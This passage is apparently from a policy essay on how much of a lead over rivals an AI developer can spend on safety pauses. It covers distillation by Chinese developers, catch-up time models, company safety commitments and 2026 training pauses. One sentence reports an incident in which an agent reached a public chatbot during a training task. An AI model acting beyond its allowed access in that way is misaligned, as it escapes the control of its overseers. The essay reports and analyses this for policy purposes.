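*America First* acknowledges that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American models. DeepSeek, for example, introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A US official had called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither estimated how much distillation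 contributed.

Anthropic concedes that Chinese developers are innovating, but argues that this hasn't made up for their shortage of chips. If so, a follower would continue its own research after the leader stopped, but its chip supply would limit how fast that research progressed.

Diffusion also runs from follower to leader, which Gan's model leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A leader that had stopped could learn from its follower's publications and, once overtaken, copy the follower's models.

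The figures for alleged distillation suggest that copying alone doesn't determine who keeps up. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges it reported to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the number it attributed to Alibaba, yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro was among the best Chinese models when it came out. This isn't decisive, because DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, and a few thousand well-chosen answers can be useful.

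The gap has also changed more than a constant rate of diffusion would suggest. SCSP estimates from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the leading Chinese models were 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It later puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. Chinese developers could copy American models throughout this period, so access alone was not enough to keep them close in 2023. SCSP warns that these scores can't be used to separate home-grown progress from distillation.

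Raman and colleagues offer a more systematic test using Arena's ratings. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail. Gan's equation would predict this, but developers might also just work harder on their weaknesses. They found no evidence that a stronger rival frontier predicted a stronger next model. This is weak evidence against diffusion, because they only checked for a pattern in past releases.

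Some of what followers learn comes from the whole field. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold during the period they studied. They attribute this to advances that all developers share, each company's own technology, and innovations in particular models. If the leader stopped, universities and other companies would continue to publish, and the compute needed to reach the leader's level would continue to fall.

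In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. The most useful check is to compare that figure with a real follower's compute. Estimates in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* imply that DeepSeek had 10% to 20% as much compute as OpenAI, around ten times the share in Gan's example. If DeepSeek used its chips as well as OpenAI did, it would catch up in roughly seven to nine months, according to the table of followers.

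That estimate depends on Gan's assumption that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could produce only about a fifth of the progress it needed to stay six months behind, and diffusion would have to supply the rest, as in Gan's example. Chinese developers may also get less research out of each chip, since the software for Chinese hardware is worse. Catching up could therefore take twelve months, but a leader would be safer assuming eight.

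### Lengthening the catch-up time

A leader can gain time by making itself harder to copy or by slowing the follower's own research. Gan simulates three such changes, each starting from a catch-up time of 12 months.

| Change when the leader stops | New catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25% | 13.5 |
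| Halving the rate of diffusion | 14.9 |

Halving diffusion helps the most, but only because this follower depends on it so heavily. The follower needs 14.9 months to catch up if the leader halves diffusion by improving its security, but only 7.6 months if diffusion is half as fast because the follower has been doing more of its own research all along. An official who learned only that Chinese developers were copying less than expected therefore couldn't tell whether the American lead had become safer or more fragile.

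Copying is also hard to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. Those conversations took place through legitimate accounts, so a company can't detect them by looking for fake ones. Kratsios is more hopeful and argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls would help too, because distilling a model effectively takes a certain amount of compute.

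Anthropic also says that Chinese developers use American models as tools for their own AI research. This help wouldn't fade as the gap closed, because a rented model would be as useful for writing code in the twelfth month of a pause as in the first. It would raise *a* in Gan's equation and so shorten the catch-up time.

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could even lengthen the lead if American companies used it to improve their security. They can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so a company that races to build a much stronger system may lose it to China almost at once. But the project's simplest proposal for enforcing a pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would prevent them from training new frontier models, but anyone could still distil their best released models or use them for research.

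## How much of an uncertain lead can be spent

A developer never knows exactly how long its rivals would need to catch up. Before it can promise to spend a lead on safety, it has to decide how sure it must be that it has one. Companies' published promises are vague about this.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has come closest to committing to use a lead for safety, by promising to delay development if it alone can automate AI research. The promise requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic doesn't define "clear" or "soon" numerically, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. If it can't tell how close a rival is, it lacks clear evidence and so has no obligation to delay.

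Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard, and delay until it does. This requires evidence about all of them, so a single secretive developer could keep the promise from ever applying.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise for the opposite situation, in which it is behind. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That is more precise than Anthropic's wording, but a company would still have to estimate a rival's chances from outside.

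Other clauses let a developer do less when its rivals are careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not survive. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 went further, warning that the company might follow its protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. Neither clause requires a company to slow down because it is ahead.

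### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause whenever it couldn't keep the risks acceptable, whether or not it was ahead. But the policy always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research centre GovAI, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

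Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that responsible developers shouldn't slow down alone when others won't, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He also thinks the old policy asked for something that would take more time than any lead could provide. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state-backed thieves within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without a pause that could last years. Anthropic has rarely been more than a few months ahead of its American rivals.

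Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company pausing alone without clear evidence of danger would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic, for example, adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky does accept that a lone pause might one day be the best way to warn others of the danger.

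Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have pushed others to act, while admitting to high risks in a report would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Overall, they view the new policy fairly positively.

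Recent events slightly support the signalling argument. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay, and it may already have had its proposal ready.

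Amodei justified the delay by a higher standard of safety, not by Anthropic's lead. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this in time, or to act on it. The same doubt applies to any promise that depends on what a company believes about itself or its lead.

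### Choosing the length of a pause

A leader that wanted to put numbers on such a promise could start with its estimate of the catch-up time and the uncertainty around it. If the estimate follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the chance that a pause of *t* months costs it the lead is

Φ((t − m)/s)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Suppose the leader estimates six months, with a standard deviation of two. The table shows how many months it can pause at each level of risk, against one follower and against three equally close ones whose progress is independent.

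| Accepted risk of losing the lead | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

A leader that pauses for the full six months has only an even chance of still being ahead of one follower. To keep the risk of being overtaken at 10%, it can pause for only 3.4 months, leaving 2.6 months in reserve. With three followers, it must stay ahead of all of them, so the risk from each can be only about 3.5% to keep the total at 10%. If it considered only one of them and paused for 3.4 months, its real risk would be 27%.

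In practice, the leader's errors in estimating its lead over each follower aren't independent. If it has overestimated its own models, it has overestimated its lead over all three. If the errors were completely shared, three followers would be no more dangerous than one, so at a 10% risk the leader can spend somewhere between 2.4 and 3.4 months of its lead.

Not all of the 2.4 months is available for safety work. The estimate describes the follower as it was when the leader last had news of it, so if the news is two weeks old, two weeks have already passed. If the leader also needs two weeks to restart its training runs, 1.4 months remain, or about six weeks. Two weeks is optimistic for the age of the news, because developers sometimes keep a model in-house for two or three months. A leader that relied on its rivals' releases could use up the full 2.4 months before its pause began.

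A leader with better information about its lead could pause for longer, even if the lead didn't change. If it could halve the standard deviation of its estimate to one month, it could pause for 4.7 months at a 10% risk against one follower, and for 4.2 months against three. If the standard deviation were three months, the figures would be 2.2 and 0.5 months. Running the same tests on every company's best internal model could therefore add more than a month to the time a leader can safely pause.

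The normal curve probably understates the risk of a very short lead, because a rival may already have a better model that it hasn't released. If the chance of this is 5%, a leader that accepts a total risk of 10% can pause for 2.8 months against a single follower, down from 3.4. If the chance is 10%, it can't pause at all. This rule is arguably too strict, since a leader whose rival already has a better model has lost its lead whether or not it pauses. A better rule would count only the risk that the pause adds.

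The choice of 10% also needs a reason. Against one follower, each week of pausing beyond 3.4 months adds about two percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. Ending the pause at 3.4 months makes sense if losing the lead is about 50 times as bad as a week of safety work is good. A leader whose closest rival is reckless might put the ratio much higher and end the pause sooner. If the rival is about as careful as the leader, losing first place does much less harm, and the leader can justify a longer pause.

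Six months is also far too long for a lead between rivals in the same country, which can be only weeks apart. If the leader estimates its lead at one month, with a standard deviation of half a month, and accepts a 10% risk, it can pause for 11 days.

We can apply the same arithmetic to Anthropic's promise. Suppose "soon" means within three months and "clear evidence" means 95% confidence. A leader with the six-month estimate would be only 93% sure that one follower needed more than three months, and 81% sure that all three followers did. Both figures are below 95%, so it wouldn't have to delay, even though its best guess was that its lead was six months.

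### What safety steps cost in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* traces the company's August measures to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

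OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time suspending training and tests of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites an account linking this pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The table compares these interruptions with the time outside tests and reviews take.

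| Safety step | Calendar time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's pause in its riskier training environments | several weeks |
| OpenAI's pause from late September | probably under 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 2.5–7 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run | at least 6 weeks |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 22 days |
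| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days |
| Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks |
| Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI | 4 months |

The figure for OpenAI's September pause is inferred from its release of a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the low end of the range is the time from 31 October to 17 November, and the high end is the time from 1 October to 17 November. Anthropic asks its reviewers to meet the 30-day figure for a risk report, but they may take longer.

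Each step in the table except Apollo Research's assignment fits into 3.4 months, but some can't start until others have finished. A six-week repair followed by a 30-day outside review takes 2.4 months. That is the entire allowance against three followers, before any deduction for outdated information or a slow restart.

Some safety steps use computing power instead of time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs. If that applied to all its training, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the monitoring would set OpenAI back by about three and a half weeks. Unlike the delay from a pause, this delay doesn't grow from month to month, so a leader could keep the monitoring going for years.

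#### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him comparing it with leads that are rarely more than a few months among American companies and rarely more than 6 to 12 months over China. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up almost half of the largest lead Anthropic could normally expect over its American competitors.

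Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The difference arises because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. UA.News reports that smaller-scale experiments continue and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay. Even if the next big model comes out six weeks late, the methods for the model after it may hardly be delayed.

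Lifland's model gives a much larger effect for a shorter delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in its own AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The effect is larger because the wait slows every round in which AI helps to build its successor, while a late pretraining run happens only once. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to how much of a developer's lead it uses up.

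Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one set of pretraining runs and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had several unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that had been announced so publicly.

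Anthropic has at least begun moving engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work. UA.News reports that dozens have moved and more than 100 others are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Such security work recovers some of the lead it uses, because a developer stays ahead for longer when its model is harder to steal.

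#### Did anyone lose ground?

OpenAI's August pause had no visible effect on its position, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September slightly ahead of Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index. OpenAI fell behind in the autumn after pausing training again and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but a single release, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed the gap.

The pauses may still have set the companies back. At the usual rate of progress, a two-week pause would lose a company about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, and a six-week pause about 1.7. The uncertainty in a single model's score is several times as large, so the index couldn't have detected either loss. Both companies also interrupted their work in August, so comparing them would hide part of the loss. A comparison of released models leaves out whatever each company had not released.

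According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its training pause hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, because it is asking for common rules that would also bind its rivals. But its complaint matches the calculation above, in which most of the lost time comes from not knowing enough about the followers.

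Anthropic announced its delay only four days ago, too recently to have affected its rank. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently weren't alarmed. They may have agreed with Lifland that the delay would set Anthropic back very little, or they may have been reacting to something else.

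These cases show that a large developer can interrupt part of its work for a few weeks and stay near the front. No leader in these cases stopped for months while its rivals continued, so the cases can't show what would happen to one that stopped everything for 3.4 months.

### Spending less, or spending early

Amodei would spend little of an uncertain lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down without stopping. He also sees a drawback to having a lead, since the company in front speeds up the whole field, though it has more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

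Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. He expects that making superintelligent systems safe will take many years, longer than he thinks the American lead will last, so he would use the lead to negotiate. An early pause would show China that the United States was serious and give the two countries time to agree on a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Under this plan, the lead has to last as long as the talks, which could take less time than the safety work.

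A lead that nobody spends may also disappear. Suppose a theft or a rival's breakthrough has a 5% chance each month of wiping it out. A leader that saves its lead for a year then has a 54% chance of keeping it. Waiting is worthwhile only if a month of safety work a year from now will be worth at least 1.85 times as much as a month of it today. It might be, if AI systems double the pace of safety research by then. But someone who thinks people will still do the important parts of that research, or that theft is more likely than assumed here, should prefer to start now.

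A leader can also be unaware that it is ahead. If every company assumes that its rivals have better unreleased models, the leader will keep racing against models that don't exist. thezvi thinks that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for unreleased models to Epoch's average of seven months. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the path America had already taken, and concludes that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than many people expect.

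ChinaTalk also describes holding finished models back longer before release, which would gain time while giving up less of the lead. If learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies keep their models in-house for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the true gap may hardly change. The leader would gain half a year to test each model before release. But its own systems would keep advancing internally, so the delay would not address dangers that begin inside the company.

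When the estimate of the lead is poor, pausing in stages has clear advantages over fixing one long pause in advance. Anthropic's delay roughly follows this approach. It runs until January, and WPXI reports that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. A leader could add a second condition and extend only if its rivals had advanced no faster than it expected. Each check would reduce the uncertainty, so the leader could hold less time in reserve. The drawback is that staff may not begin a four-month repair if they think they will have only six weeks.

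Amodei also proposes that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Because the rule would apply to every American developer, none would lose ground to another American developer, and these domestic leads are the shortest. The delay would instead shorten the lead over China, which is several times as long.
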